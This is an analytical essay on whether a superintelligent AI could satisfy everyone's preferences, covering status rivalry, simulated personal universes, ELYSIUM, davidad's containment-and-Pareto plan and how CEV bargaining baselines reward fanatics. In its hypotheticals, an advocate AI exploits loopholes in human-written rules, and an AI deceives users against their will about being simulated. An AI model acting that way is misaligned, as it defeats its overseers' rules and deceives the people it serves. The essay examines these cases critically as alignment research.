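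Some people also refuse to put a price on the thing in dispute. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested this in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007) by presenting Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students with hypothetical peace deals. In these deals, the participants' own side gave up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions also offered money or other material benefits, while in others the opposing side gave up something it held sacred.

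Among participants who thought their side should never trade the thing away, adding material benefits *increased* anger and support for violence. A sacrifice by the other side reduced both, even though it brought no material gain. The deals were hypothetical, and less opposition is not the same as acceptance. Still, the result suggests that someone who turns down a large sum might accept something else, and that an AI that tried to buy consent from such people could make matters worse.

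### More ladders to climb

If Ana mostly wants to be the best chess player in town and Ben mostly wants to be the best singer, both can get what they most want. Suppose Ana values being the better chess player at 80 and being the better singer at 20, while Ben's values are the reverse. Each gets 80 if Ana wins at chess and Ben wins at singing, but if one of them wins both, the other gets nothing.

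The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed something similar for self-esteem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People judge how well they do something by how well others do it. In his example, a man in a remote village sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150 while his neighbours each sink one, and he thinks he is very good until a professional arrives. Nozick thought that making people equal along one dimension wouldn't end these comparisons, because people would move on to another. He saw more promise in a society with many dimensions and no common view of which ones matter most, so that each person can give weight to what he does well.

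Many small zero-sum contests add up to zero if everybody cares equally about each one. The total is not zero in the example, because Ana loses only 20 when Ben outsings her. New contests help only if winning one matters about as much to the winner as winning a bigger one would have, and the losers mind less.

Either condition can fail. People may see some rankings as more prestigious than others, so a champion at an obscure board game knows that nobody outside his club is impressed. Being first among ten may also feel less satisfying than being first among ten thousand. And it isn't clear how far people can choose which comparisons they care about. A singing prize may not console Ben if he can't help wanting to be rich.

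Evidence that people care most about *local* rank gives some reason for optimism. Frank cites a study by David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite, which found that women were 16 to 25% more likely to look for a paid job if a sister's husband earned more than their own. If people compare themselves mainly with relatives and colleagues, a great many of them can be first in their own group, though every family and office also has someone at the bottom. So a person who wants only to be first at something can be satisfied, but a person who wants never to be below anybody can be satisfied only if he doesn't compare himself with those above him.

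This bears on a pessimistic argument about AI. Suppose an AI has to give people what they value without changing their values, and what they value is being better than others. The task looks impossible. The AI cannot replace the wish with a harmless substitute, because that would change what people value. Giving everyone the feeling of high status would also fail, because people want to be above others, not merely to feel that they are. If the AI tried to raise average satisfaction with rank, it might even do best by reducing the number of people.

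The argument holds for people who all insist on coming first in the same ranking. It is much weaker for people who care about different rankings or compare themselves with different people, and it doesn't account for those who would accept a lower rank in exchange for something else. The AI could introduce Ana to chess and Ben to singing without changing what either of them wants.

Creating more status rankings does little to satisfy the other preferences. A ruler who wants to dominate his subjects needs people beneath him in the ranking that governs their lives. A government that wants sole possession of a holy city won't accept a different city instead.

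### What abundance changes

Great wealth might make all these conflicts seem minor. The engineer Eric Drexler calls futures "Paretotopian" if advanced technology makes nearly everyone in them much better off by their own standards. He argues that when the possible gains are large enough, people could lose far more by fighting than they could gain by taking a bigger share.

Suppose two blocs each own half the world's wealth, and AI could multiply the total by a thousand. If they share the gains equally, each becomes a thousand times richer. If one takes everything, it becomes two thousand times richer, which is only one more doubling. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a bloc, and a failed attempt would leave it no richer than today, it should try to take everything only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 91%.

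The calculation assumes that each bloc cares about its own wealth. If a bloc cares only about how its wealth compares with its rival's, an equally shared thousandfold gain is worth nothing to it, because the two are still equal. It would benefit only from taking the rival's share. Abundance therefore does not make a purely positional conflict milder, and it gives both blocs more to spend on the conflict.

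In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch (1976) argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. Growth may even make them more expensive to satisfy. Becker and colleagues find that the price of status rises as a society gets richer, because consumption grows but the number of high positions doesn't. In the example with 100 coins, Ana and Ben were equally well off when the person in the low position had 60 more coins than the other. With 1,000 coins, the difference would have to be 600.

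But greater wealth makes it easier to compensate people who are willing to trade. With 1,000 coins, the person in the low position gets 800 and is much better off than before, even though the high position is no easier to reach. Abundance also ends conflicts caused only by scarcity, such as the swimmers' competition for seashore.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers what people with different moral views might achieve by trading in a very wealthy future. If they want different things, they could each get much of what they want. For example, people who care about keeping the Earth wild could leave the resources of distant galaxies to people who want to build there. The essay also warns that threats could destroy much of this value. Someone who wants others to suffer would find such a trade hard to make, because the others most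 want to prevent what he wants. Abundance could also make it much easier for him to do harm.

### Separate worlds

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) suggests that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, give each person a simulated universe and keep adjusting it to suit them. AI designers could then stop looking for one set of values that everybody can accept. The other inhabitants of a universe could be like video game characters, who act like people but have no experiences. A user could be a king, a villain or even a slave. People could also share a universe if they agreed on its values, with the right to a "divorce" if they stopped getting on.

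Giving people separate simulated worlds would settle many disputes about exclusive control. Ruth and Daniel could each have a perfect copy of their mother's house, on a street where the other had never lived. This wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to be the only owner of the original house, or to govern the physical world that contains the computers running the simulations.

Yampolskiy claims that the plan is strictly better for everyone who doesn't want other people to have less suitable universes. The exception covers people with antagonistic preferences, and he lists agents with extreme preferences among the plan's weaknesses because they might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world. But he overlooks people who want rank among real people. They may wish nobody harm and still be unable to get what they want from an invented society.

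Suppose Ana wants to outrank Ben, and her universe contains a simulated Ben who always comes second. This may satisfy her. People can feel inferior to a fictional character, so perhaps they can also enjoy being superior to one. But if she wants the real Ben to come second, the simulation won't satisfy her as long as she knows it is one.

Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable to make users "forget" that they are in a simulation, to protect them from *solipsism syndrome*, a feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. Forgetting would also hide the problem with rank. Ana would believe that she had beaten Ben, and Ben, in his own universe, would believe that he had beaten her, though at least one of them would be wrong.

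Whether this counts as agreement depends on what Ana says before she enters. If someone explains the whole plan and she accepts it, she has chosen a pleasant illusion over a real contest, and her consent is genuine even though she later forgets it. If she refuses, the plan can please her only by deceiving her against her will. A sadist who only wants the enjoyment might likewise accept a simulated victim, but a spiteful person would refuse.

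Roko (2024) proposes a related scheme in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Each person gets a separate utopia and an AI advocate to act for them. The common rules include a ban on "unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using one's utopia as a weapon. An advocate may create new people to live in a utopia if those people consent to being created.

Those new people bring back the problem of rank. Roko expects that most humans, given the resources, would want a utopia full of other people with themselves at the top, and he describes being stuck lower down as a kind of consensual harm. Ana isn't leading anyone real unless the created people have experiences, and if they do, real people rank below her. An AI could create people who were content with a low rank, so that nobody's preferences lost out, but it would have done so by choosing those people's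 preferences for them. Roko sees no neat boundary around what is acceptable here. He thinks informed consent comes closest, perhaps with a check on how much of a created person's life is miserable.

Thomas Cederborg replied to Roko's post with a case about punishment. Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate may not torture Steve, so it sets out to horrify him by creating OldSteve, a mind that Steve regards as a version of himself. OldSteve consents to being created because he believes he has a duty to exist, and he then suffers terribly because of how his own mind works. Steve is horrified, but nobody has tortured OldSteve, and the advocate has broken none of the stated rules.

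Rule-makers could ban this particular trick. Cederborg argues more broadly that Steve's only protection is a set of rules written by humans, and that an AI much cleverer than those humans is looking for a way round them. Roko answered that the rules could come from AI-assisted negotiation, and that the AIs enforcing them could be as powerful as the advocates. He also thought separation would remove most of the need for policing, since most human conflicts arise between people who live close together. That is probably true of burglary and noisy neighbours, but less true of religious hatred, which people often feel towards groups they have never met.

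Roko also suggested settling the remaining disputes by letting anyone stop a computation in someone else's utopia if they gave up as many resources as the computation used. Both sides' resources would then be destroyed. He hoped that this loss would encourage people to negotiate. Cederborg pointed out that the loss would matter little to people who don't need much. If 55% of the population, holding 55% of the resources, gave up most of their share to wipe out everyone else's, they would still have 10% of the original total, which might be plenty for a simple life. Roko replied that the system should forbid threats, and that a majority with such wishes would prevent anyone from building ELYSIUM in the first place. Forbidding threats doesn't help against people who would rather destroy others' resources than keep their own, because they aren't threatening anyone to get something else.

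Roko's other safeguard was a "cosmic block", which would keep Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg objected that the block would have to erase Bob's memories of Steve, along with every conversation Bob ever had about him, and that the advocate might still track Steve down through his effects on other people. Even a block that worked perfectly wouldn't give Bob what he wants, which is for any heretic to be punished, whether or not he has heard of them. He might be content if the block led him to believe that no heretics were left, but only because he was mistaken.

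## Whether two people can block every agreement

Few people insist as firmly as Bob does that an AI must punish heretics, but a strict consensus scheme would give each of them a veto. Cederborg argues that no such scheme can work for humanity as a whole, because among billions of people somebody will always find it unacceptable for an AI to leave heretics alone, and somebody else will find it unacceptable for the AI to punish them. If he is right, creating a powerful AI can never be a Pareto improvement.

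### A plan that only allows Pareto improvements

Cederborg was replying to an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, davidad proposes keeping a superintelligent AI inside a secure computer system. People would take from it only plans for limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, each with a proof that it met written safety conditions. He put the chance that the whole approach would work in time at about 30%.

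The last of the 13 problems on the list is how to treat everyone fairly. In davidad's view, people who propose to change the world with AI have an ethical duty to come as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens. His practical reason was that engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals. He proposed looking for a Nash bargaining solution with a random-dictator baseline.

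Cederborg first objected that a randomly chosen fanatic could have the AI torture everyone he considered a heretic, and that other people would make terrible concessions to avoid this. He had raised the same problem with Parliamentarian CEV, a later version of Yudkowsky's proposal. davidad answered that the random dictator would not have that power. The first of the two baselines in davidad's plan is a world without superintelligence. The plan rules out any option that leaves somebody worse off than in that world, and the dictator can only choose among the rest.

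Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people affected, and the AI could bring about four outcomes.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 10 | 10 |
| Ana rules Ben | 30 | 5 |
| Ana gets most of the benefits | 20 | 12 |
| Ben gets most of the benefits | 12 | 20 |
| They share the benefits | 17 | 17 |

The first baseline rules out Ana's rule, because Ben would drop from 10 to 5. If a coin toss then decided who chose among the other three outcomes, the winner would pick the one best for them, so each could expect 16. Sharing gives each of them 17 and has the largest product of gains over 16.

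The first step protects heretics from torture, since torture would leave them worse off than a world without the AI. But Cederborg next objected that the first step would rule out every option, leaving none for the second step to choose from.

### Gregg, Jeff and Bob

Gregg and Jeff both want heretics punished, but they have different religions and disagree about who is a heretic. Between them they consider everyone a heretic, themselves included. Cederborg's argument, which he made in a comment on davidad's list, goes roughly as follows:

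1. If a change improves the life of anyone Gregg considers a heretic, Gregg counts it as a loss, whatever he gets in return. Jeff does the same with the people he considers heretics.
2. Everyone is a heretic to Gregg or to Jeff.
3. Any change that improves anybody's life is therefore a loss for Gregg or for Jeff.
4. Punishing heretics would leave them worse off than they would be without the AI, so that isn't a Pareto improvement either.

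These steps leave a small gap. They show that no acceptable change can improve anyone's life, but people who hate each other enough may prefer a change that makes both their lives worse, as Ana and Ben did when *ab* was above 1. Gregg might likewise accept his own punishment to see Jeff punished, and Jeff might agree. Cederborg closes the gap by supposing that neither man would tolerate an AI that neglects its duty to punish heretics. This rules out an AI that punishes only the two of them, because it would let billions of others off.

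Bob thinks that anyone as powerful as the AI has a duty to punish heretics such as Dave, and that an AI which fails in this duty is unethical. He can hold this view without minding that heretics have good lives, so his case requires less hatred. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave would rather have no AI than one that punishes him. A powerful AI will either punish Dave or not, so either Dave or Bob will be worse off than without it.

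This argument is valid with only one Bob and one Dave, but it requires that neither would accept a compromise or compensation. If Bob would be content with Dave spending an hour in the stocks, and Dave would agree to that for a million coins, the AI could pay Dave and satisfy them both. Cederborg therefore supposes that Dave's objection is also very strong, and it could be a matter of principle.

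Cederborg argues that Bob isn't bizarre, since each part of his outlook is common. Many people think that a trained firefighter at a burning building has duties that a bystander doesn't. They may despise a man who could have safely reported a serious crime and didn't bother. Plenty of people say that heretics deserve to burn in hell, and some presumably believe it. Many also care a great deal about who is in charge, even when it makes no difference to their own lives.

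It doesn't follow that the combination is common. Someone can have all these attitudes and still prefer an AI that cures his daughter's cancer to no AI at all. Cederborg accepts that some fanatics would back down when faced with real danger, but his argument requires only one who wouldn't.

### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

The forum commenter Martin Randall questioned this argument in a 2025 exchange with Cederborg, part of which appears in *All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies*. In his example, nine heretics and one fanatic each own a cake. One button produces a cake and works twenty times, and another produces torture. Each heretic's utility is the number of cakes he gets minus the torture he gets. The fanatic's utility is the number of cakes he gets, plus the torture the heretics get, minus the cakes they get.

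Randall proposed giving eleven of the twenty new cakes to the fanatic and one to each of the nine heretics. Each heretic gains 1, and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, so everybody is better off and nobody is tortured. With an equal split of two cakes each, the fanatic would lose 16, because he would get two cakes while the heretics got eighteen.

Randall admitted that his division wasn't especially fair, but Nash's rule would choose it if the baseline is no new cakes. The product of the ten gains is 2. If the cakes can be cut, giving each heretic 5% more lowers the product to about 1.7, and giving each 5% less lowers it to about 1.8.

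The fanatic in this example hates a heretic's cake exactly as much as he likes his own. If he instead loses *h* units of utility for every cake a heretic gets, he will accept any division that gives him at least *h* times as many cakes as the heretics get in total. The heretics can therefore share at most 20/(1 + *h*) cakes.

| Fanatic's loss per heretic's cake (*h*) | Most the heretics can share if cakes can be cut | Most they can share in whole cakes |
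|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 0 |

All nine heretics can get a whole cake only if *h* is no more than 11/9, or about 1.2. If the cakes can be cut, each heretic can get at least a few crumbs for any finite *h*.

Even when the heretics can't get anything, the fanatic can have all twenty cakes without making anyone worse off, since the heretics don't mind him having them. If they did mind, even a fairly mild dislike could cause a deadlock. With *h* at 1, no division would suit all ten people if each heretic lost more than a ninth of a unit for every cake the fanatic got.

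The fanatic's appetite also limits what he will agree to, because abundance can make up for his hatred only if he has a use for more of something. If he wants only five more cakes and *h* is 1, the heretics can share no more than five, even if the button works a million times. If he is fasting and wants no cake, they can't have any unless he wants something else.

The result is more disturbing if the fanatic has a stronger taste for torture and values each unit at 3. He would then give a heretic one of his cakes in exchange for torturing him by one unit. The fanatic would lose 2, because he has one less cake and a heretic has one more, but he would gain 3 from the torture. The heretic would break even, so slightly more cake would leave them both better off. A rule that allows only Pareto improvements therefore permits torture if the victim accepts enough in return.

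Randall argued that Pareto improvements exist as long as the possible gains outweigh people's wish to reduce one another's utility. He thought this was probably true in the real world, because fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. This trade is some evidence about typical fanatics, but a fanatical baker who sells bread to heretics cannot stop them from buying it elsewhere. He might behave differently if he could veto their whole future.

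### Refusal at any price

Cederborg answered the cake example by introducing Bob, who would reject an unethical AI no matter how much it gave him. This is an *unconditional refusal*, a preference that no compensation can outweigh. In the cake example, this would be like making *h* infinite.

A strong but finite objection can also make someone impossible to bribe. Suppose Bob rates a world without AI at 0 and a world run by an unethical AI at −150, leaving aside what he would get from it. If the best life an AI could give him would add only 100, no offer can win him over. Real people could be in Bob's position, because there may be a limit to how much anyone can enjoy.

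It is hard to estimate how many people have such objections. In survey figures Randall cites, over 20% of people said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two. If they mean it, their *a* towards that person is at least 0.5. More than 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and their answers don't show whether they would change their minds for a good enough offer.

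Unconditional refusals can also conflict without any ill will. Cederborg imagines two believers in ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose, who disagree about which period had the right version of it. Builders once used the stones of an older temple for a newer one, which was later destroyed too. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple from these stones must do so. Ahmose believes the same about the newer temple. Each regards an AI that neglects its duty as they see it as unethical, and would rather have no AI than an unethical one.

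Most people would be happy for the AI to rebuild either temple, and neither demand would harm anybody. But the AI can't use the same stones for both temples, so it can't satisfy both Intef and Ahmose. Randall suggested that the universe, with its septillions of reachable stars, offers so many possible actions that some of them should suit everyone. That abundance helps when people want more of something, but not when one person demands a particular thing and another forbids it.

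### Ways around Bob

Randall estimated about a 20% chance that people like Bob would leave no possible Pareto improvements, though he warned that his numbers weren't very stable. He had several reasons to think the AI could find a way around this problem.

Randall suggested that Bob might change his mind, since CEV would consult him only after reflection, and heresy might mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe. Randall also doubted that Bob's position made sense. Heretics already go unpunished in the world without AI, and if there were no heretics, Bob would have no objection to the AI. Randall concluded that Bob's objection was only a means to something else.

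Cederborg replied that Bob objects to who decides the fate of the world. Both worlds contain unpunished heretics, but only one has an unethical AI in charge. Cederborg seems right that Bob's objection isn't merely instrumental. A person may hate to see murderers go free for its own sake, even though he would have nothing to object to in a world without murder.

The point about heresy is more convincing. Daniel would stop wanting Ruth punished if he learned that she hadn't forged the will, and Bob might stop wanting Dave punished if he learned that his religion was false. Cederborg insists that Bob *values* Dave's punishment and doesn't merely believe that Dave deserves it. Still, such values often depend on beliefs about God, which better information could change. Better information would be less likely to change Bob's mind if he wanted the AI to punish murderers, since they did kill people.

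Cederborg also thinks that Bob's judgment would be unusually stable under reflection because it is so simple. A man who commits murder remains a murderer however much he gives to charity afterwards. Bob applies the same reasoning to the AI, so its good deeds don't affect his judgment.

The veto disappears only if everyone who shares Bob's view gives it up. Suppose 8,000 people hold it, and each has a 99.9% chance of giving it up on reflection. If their chances are independent, about eight of them will keep it, and the chance that none will is about 0.03%. But the chances may not be independent. If they all hold the view because of the same mistake, one fact could change all their minds. Randall gave a 20% chance that Bob's beliefs wouldn't survive reflection. As an estimate for the whole group, that seems more reasonable than the independent calculation would suggest.

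Randall also proposed two ways around the duty to punish. The scheme could produce an AI that couldn't punish Dave and so had no duty to, or it could produce many AIs of roughly human ability, each improving the world a little without deciding its fate. He thought there was about a 50% chance that some option would be compatible with Bob's principles. Cederborg answered that Bob would blame the AI that created these successors. For Bob, creating an AI that can't punish Dave is as bad as leaving Dave unpunished, and filling the world with lesser AIs also decides its fate.

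These answers are consistent, but they require Bob to hold increasingly specific views. Someone who believes that nobody has a duty to do the impossible might well accept an AI that couldn't punish. Bob also might not object to everything in davidad's plan, which relies on limited tasks. An AI that only designed water pipes wouldn't be deciding the fate of the world. Gregg and Jeff would still object to it, because the pipes would supply water to heretics.

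Randall was about 80% confident that delegates who knew everything and had reflected for an eternity would find some ingenious solution. Cederborg replied that even clever delegates can find a Pareto improvement only if one exists. Under the plan, they would negotiate only over options that had already passed the test, so if none passed, they would have nothing to negotiate over. If they could add options by stretching the definition of a Pareto improvement, the delegates of fanatics could do the same to bring back the punishment of heretics, and the test would no longer protect Dave.

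### Pretending to be Bob

A person who would accept compensation has a reason to pretend that he wouldn't, or at least that he would need a great deal of it. Suppose the fanatic in the cake example really loses 1 for each cake a heretic gets, but the others have to rely on the number he claims when they divide the cakes by Nash's rule.

| Loss he claims per heretic's cake | Heretics' cakes | Fanatic's cakes | His true gain |
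|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 17 | 1 | 19 | 18 |

The more hatred he claims, the more cake he gets. But if he exaggerates so much that the others think he would reject every offer, they will give up and he will get nothing. His best strategy is to refuse every deal except one that suits him very well.

If several people bluff about the least they will accept, they can block a deal that all of them would have accepted. One heretic might copy the fanatic and threaten to veto any division that gave him fewer than five cakes. If the fanatic has sworn not to accept fewer than seventeen, their demands add up to twenty-two cakes, and there are only twenty. Neither can back down without admitting that he was bluffing.

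An AI that could read people's real preferences would catch the liars, but it would also reward people for becoming harder to please. If a sect knew the AI would examine everyone's preferences in twenty years, it could bring up its children to be horrified by small concessions. The children wouldn't be lying, so the AI would have to treat their preferences like anyone else's.

### What a unanimity rule can do

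When a rule requires everyone's acceptance and someone refuses whatever the terms, the people running it can keep the baseline, change it, filter out certain preferences (known as "laundering" them), or exclude someone.

If every veto stands, the AI does nothing. The people it would have helped get no benefit, and Bob may not be satisfied either. He thinks even an idle AI in charge of the world is unethical, so he would rather nobody had built it. Randall came to agree that if the baseline is "no superintelligence", people like Bob make Pareto improvements impossible.

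That baseline may also be unrealistic. davidad's list includes the danger that somebody else will build an unsafe superintelligence first, in which case refusing this AI wouldn't keep the world free of AI. Suppose Bob rates a world run by an unethical AI at −1,000 and everything this one could do for him at +150. If refusing it means no AI at all, he will refuse. But if refusing leaves a 90% chance that somebody else builds an AI that also ignores heretics and does nothing for him, refusing is worth −900 and accepting is worth −850, so he should accept. He would still refuse only if he would give up anything for the remaining 10% chance of a world without AI.

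Randall proposed a change of this sort, using as his baseline whatever would happen if the AI existed but took no action, including what others might then build. Bob couldn't object to the AI's existence, because it would exist either way. Cederborg responded with Bob2, who agrees with Bob about everything except idle AIs. Bob2 thinks an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything, so he prefers an idle AI to one that acts and leaves heretics unpunished. Randall found Bob2's objection much less convincing than Bob's.

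Making the baseline worse usually makes people easier to satisfy, but not always. Cederborg imagines a baseline in which the AI makes everybody feel as if they were on fire for as long as it can. Nobody would propose this baseline, but Gregg and Jeff could block any escape from it, because each would rather keep feeling this way than let the AI relieve a heretic, and everyone is a heretic to one of them. Cederborg says Gregg and Jeff would have to be far more extreme than Bob.

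Laundering would mean ignoring certain preferences while still counting the people who hold them. Economists routinely do this without saying so. In another of Cederborg's examples, an economist called Erik claims that his policy is a Pareto improvement. If told that it would make life better for heretics, and that some people want heretics to burn in hell, Erik would probably say that economic policy isn't supposed to satisfy such people, which means that his usual definition of a Pareto improvement leaves their wishes out.

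Randall suggested ignoring any wish for another person to be worse off, either throughout the negotiation or only when testing whether an option is a Pareto improvement. This would exclude the wish of a fanatic who simply wanted Dave to suffer. It might not exclude Bob's wish for the AI to be ethical, and it would not exclude Intef's and Ahmose's wishes, which are about stones. Cederborg would rather let each person influence which preferences about that person the AI adopts.

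The remaining option is to take away Bob's veto, either by excluding him or by going ahead even though he is worse off. davidad's wording leaves room for this, since he asked only for something "as close as possible" to a Pareto improvement. But somebody then has to decide whose losses are small enough to ignore. Cederborg warns that if the group is just small enough for a deal to exist, the people who can only just be persuaded to agree will dominate it, and that they may demand control over how others live. For example, if only an altruist and a Bob who would accept some deal had a veto, they might agree to make life much better for most people and much worse for heretics. The worse the world without AI would be, the more suffering for heretics the altruist might accept.

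## How a bargaining baseline can reward the wish to harm

Bob can veto an agreement, but that doesn't get him what he wants. A fanatic who is willing to bargain may do better. If a failure to agree would give him some chance of hurting other people, they will make concessions to avoid that risk, and larger ones the more they dread it. davidad's plan guards against this, but Parliamentarian CEV, the earlier proposal in which Cederborg found the problem, does not.

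### A parliament that expects a lottery

Parliamentarian CEV takes its rules from a method for deciding what to do without knowing which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggests imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates, in proportion to how likely the person deciding thinks that theory is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

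With ordinary voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could win every vote and would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that chance will settle the vote, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. This belief gives the large parties a reason to make concessions. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so there is no risk that an unpopular option wins by luck. For example, someone who thinks egoism 90% likely and utilitarianism 10% likely might live selfishly but donate part of his income to research on existential risks.

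*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea with the example of Kira, who can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry for dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. Most delegates strongly oppose the pie, and 10 strongly oppose the linguine. None strongly opposes the curry, so it probably wins, although few would have chosen it first.

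In Newberry and Ord's lottery, a delegate who gets no acceptable offer will vote for his own favourite. If all talks fail, the result is therefore a random-dictator lottery, and the delegates judge every offer against that baseline. Newberry and Ord don't want to call their own lottery a "random dictator", because the delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise.

Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage that everyone has a reason to bargain with even small minorities. They also argue that the parliament resists fanaticism, since a theory can't get more delegates by treating every decision as momentous. But delegates can win more concessions with the same few votes if the others dread what they would vote for. This may do little damage among moral theories, which seldom aim to make other theories' supporters suffer, but it could do more among people, some of whom do want others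 to suffer.

### From moral theories to people

Arbital's 2016 page on CEV uses Bostrom's model to explain why CEV need not be a majority vote. A small group that cares a great deal about one decision can use most of its limited influence on that decision. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed, so animal-rights activists should be able to prevent it without seizing control of the AI, even if they are a small minority.

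The same rules can help a small minority that strongly wants to *cause* suffering. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows this with a thought experiment. Every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, so nobody bluffs or misunderstands what they want. The delegates vote once, on which AI to build next. (With separate votes, as Newberry and Ord concede, a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.) A tiny number of fanatics regard everybody else as heretics and sincerely want them to suffer as much as possible. The bargaining then goes as follows:

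1. The fanatics' favourite option is the *maximum punishment*, in which the AI uses all its ingenuity to hurt the heretics. Their delegates will vote for it unless they get a better offer.
2. All the delegates believe that chance will settle the vote, so they think even a few votes for the maximum punishment might bring it about.
3. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a *lesser punishment*.
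4. Most heretics would rather suffer the lesser punishment than risk the maximum, so their delegates agree to vote for it.
5. The lesser punishment gets the most votes, and the AI carries it out.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a fanatic. For a heretic, a good future is worth 1, the lesser punishment −50 and the maximum punishment −1,000,000. If the talks fail, a heretic's delegate expects 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000, which is about −99. The lesser punishment is better, at −50, so the delegate accepts it.

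The heretics make concessions to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. If they all voted for the good future, it would win with 99.99% of the votes, because chance plays no part in the real count. They give in only because the rules make their delegates believe that it does.

The lesser punishment can be as terrible as the fanatics like, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a quadrillion minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for a quadrillion subjective years.

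Cederborg has also described milder cases. In one, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare this half if they vote to punish the others, and they agree because they have no other way to protect themselves. In another, a man wants everyone else punished but will settle for a harmless bonus, such as extra influence over distant galaxies, and he gets a bigger bonus if the punishment he wants is worse.

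This undermines the hopes for animals expressed on Arbital. Suppose one activist only wants animals not to suffer, while another also wants to punish everyone who would still choose to eat meat after learning all the facts. The parliament gives the second activist far more bargaining power, because the other delegates have more to fear from his vote.

### What one per cent can demand

A comment on Cederborg's post illustrates the problem with a hypothetical group of five people. Four want to share a cake, which would be worth 1 to each of them. The fifth is a sadist who wants to spank the others, which would be worth −5 to each of them. If the five drew lots for who decides, each of the four could expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so they would rather give the sadist all the cake if he agreed not to spank anyone.

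Yudkowsky gives a larger version in a note that he added to Arbital's page in 2023. In his example, 1% of the population are "trolls", who would create Hell for everyone but themselves. He specifies that they really want this and aren't just threatening it to get a better deal. For everyone else, Hell is worth −100, a future with nothing in it is worth 0, and Heaven is worth 1. If a randomly chosen person decided, the other 99% could expect:

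0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing. The 99% would therefore let the trolls have all the resources of the future, as long as the trolls didn't use them to do harm.

More generally, let *p* be the trolls' share of the population, and let Heaven be worth 1 and Hell −*H* to everyone else. If a random person decides, everyone else can expect (1 − *p*) − *pH*, or 1 − *p*(1 + *H*). They would therefore give up as much as *p*(1 + *H*) of Heaven's value to avoid the draw. When *p* reaches 1/(1 + *H*), they would give up all of it.

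With *H* at 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99%, so Yudkowsky's 1% is barely enough. If 0.5% are trolls, the rest can expect 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, so they would concede up to 50.5% of Heaven's value. A group that small could demand everything only if Hell were at least 199 times as bad as Heaven is good.

The calculation assumes that the rest agree among themselves, so each gets the full value of 1 whichever of them decides. If they disagreed, the draw would be worse for them. Suppose 0.5% are trolls and an ordinary person gets only 0.6 on average when another ordinary person decides. The rest can then expect 0.995 × 0.6 − 0.5, or about 0.1. If they could reach a compromise among themselves worth 1 to each, they would give the trolls as much as 90% of it.

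### What they would actually get

All these figures are the most that the others would concede. The trolls would get that much if they could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Nash's rule often gives them less.

Suppose the trolls value creating Hell twice as much as owning the whole future without harming anyone, and each person's utility rises in proportion to their group's share of the future. A 1% chance of creating Hell is then worth as much to the trolls as 2% of the future, so they won't accept less than that share. The others are willing to concede everything. Nash's rule gives the trolls about 3% of the future.

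| Trolls' share of the population | What the rest expect if a random person decides | Most the rest would concede | Trolls' share of the future under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| 1% | −0.01 | Everything | 3% |
| 5% | −4.05 | Everything | 35% |
| 10% | −9.1 | Everything | Everything |

If 1% of the population only wanted resources, the rule would give them exactly 1% of the future. The wish to harm others triples the trolls' share. If they liked creating Hell fifty times as much as owning the future, they would insist on at least 50%, and Nash's rule would give them slightly more than that. Yudkowsky's conclusion that 1% could take the entire future therefore holds only if they bargain very hard or care about little except harming people. The weaker conclusion, that the wish to harm increases their share, holds in every row of the table.

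Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, find a similar result when they apply Nash's rule to moral theories. A theory to which someone gives only a 1% chance of being true can still determine the choice if, according to the more likely theory, failing to agree would be far worse than following the unlikely one.

### Objections to the argument

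In his note on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg had given more than enough reason not to bargain from a random-dictator baseline. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He thought humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

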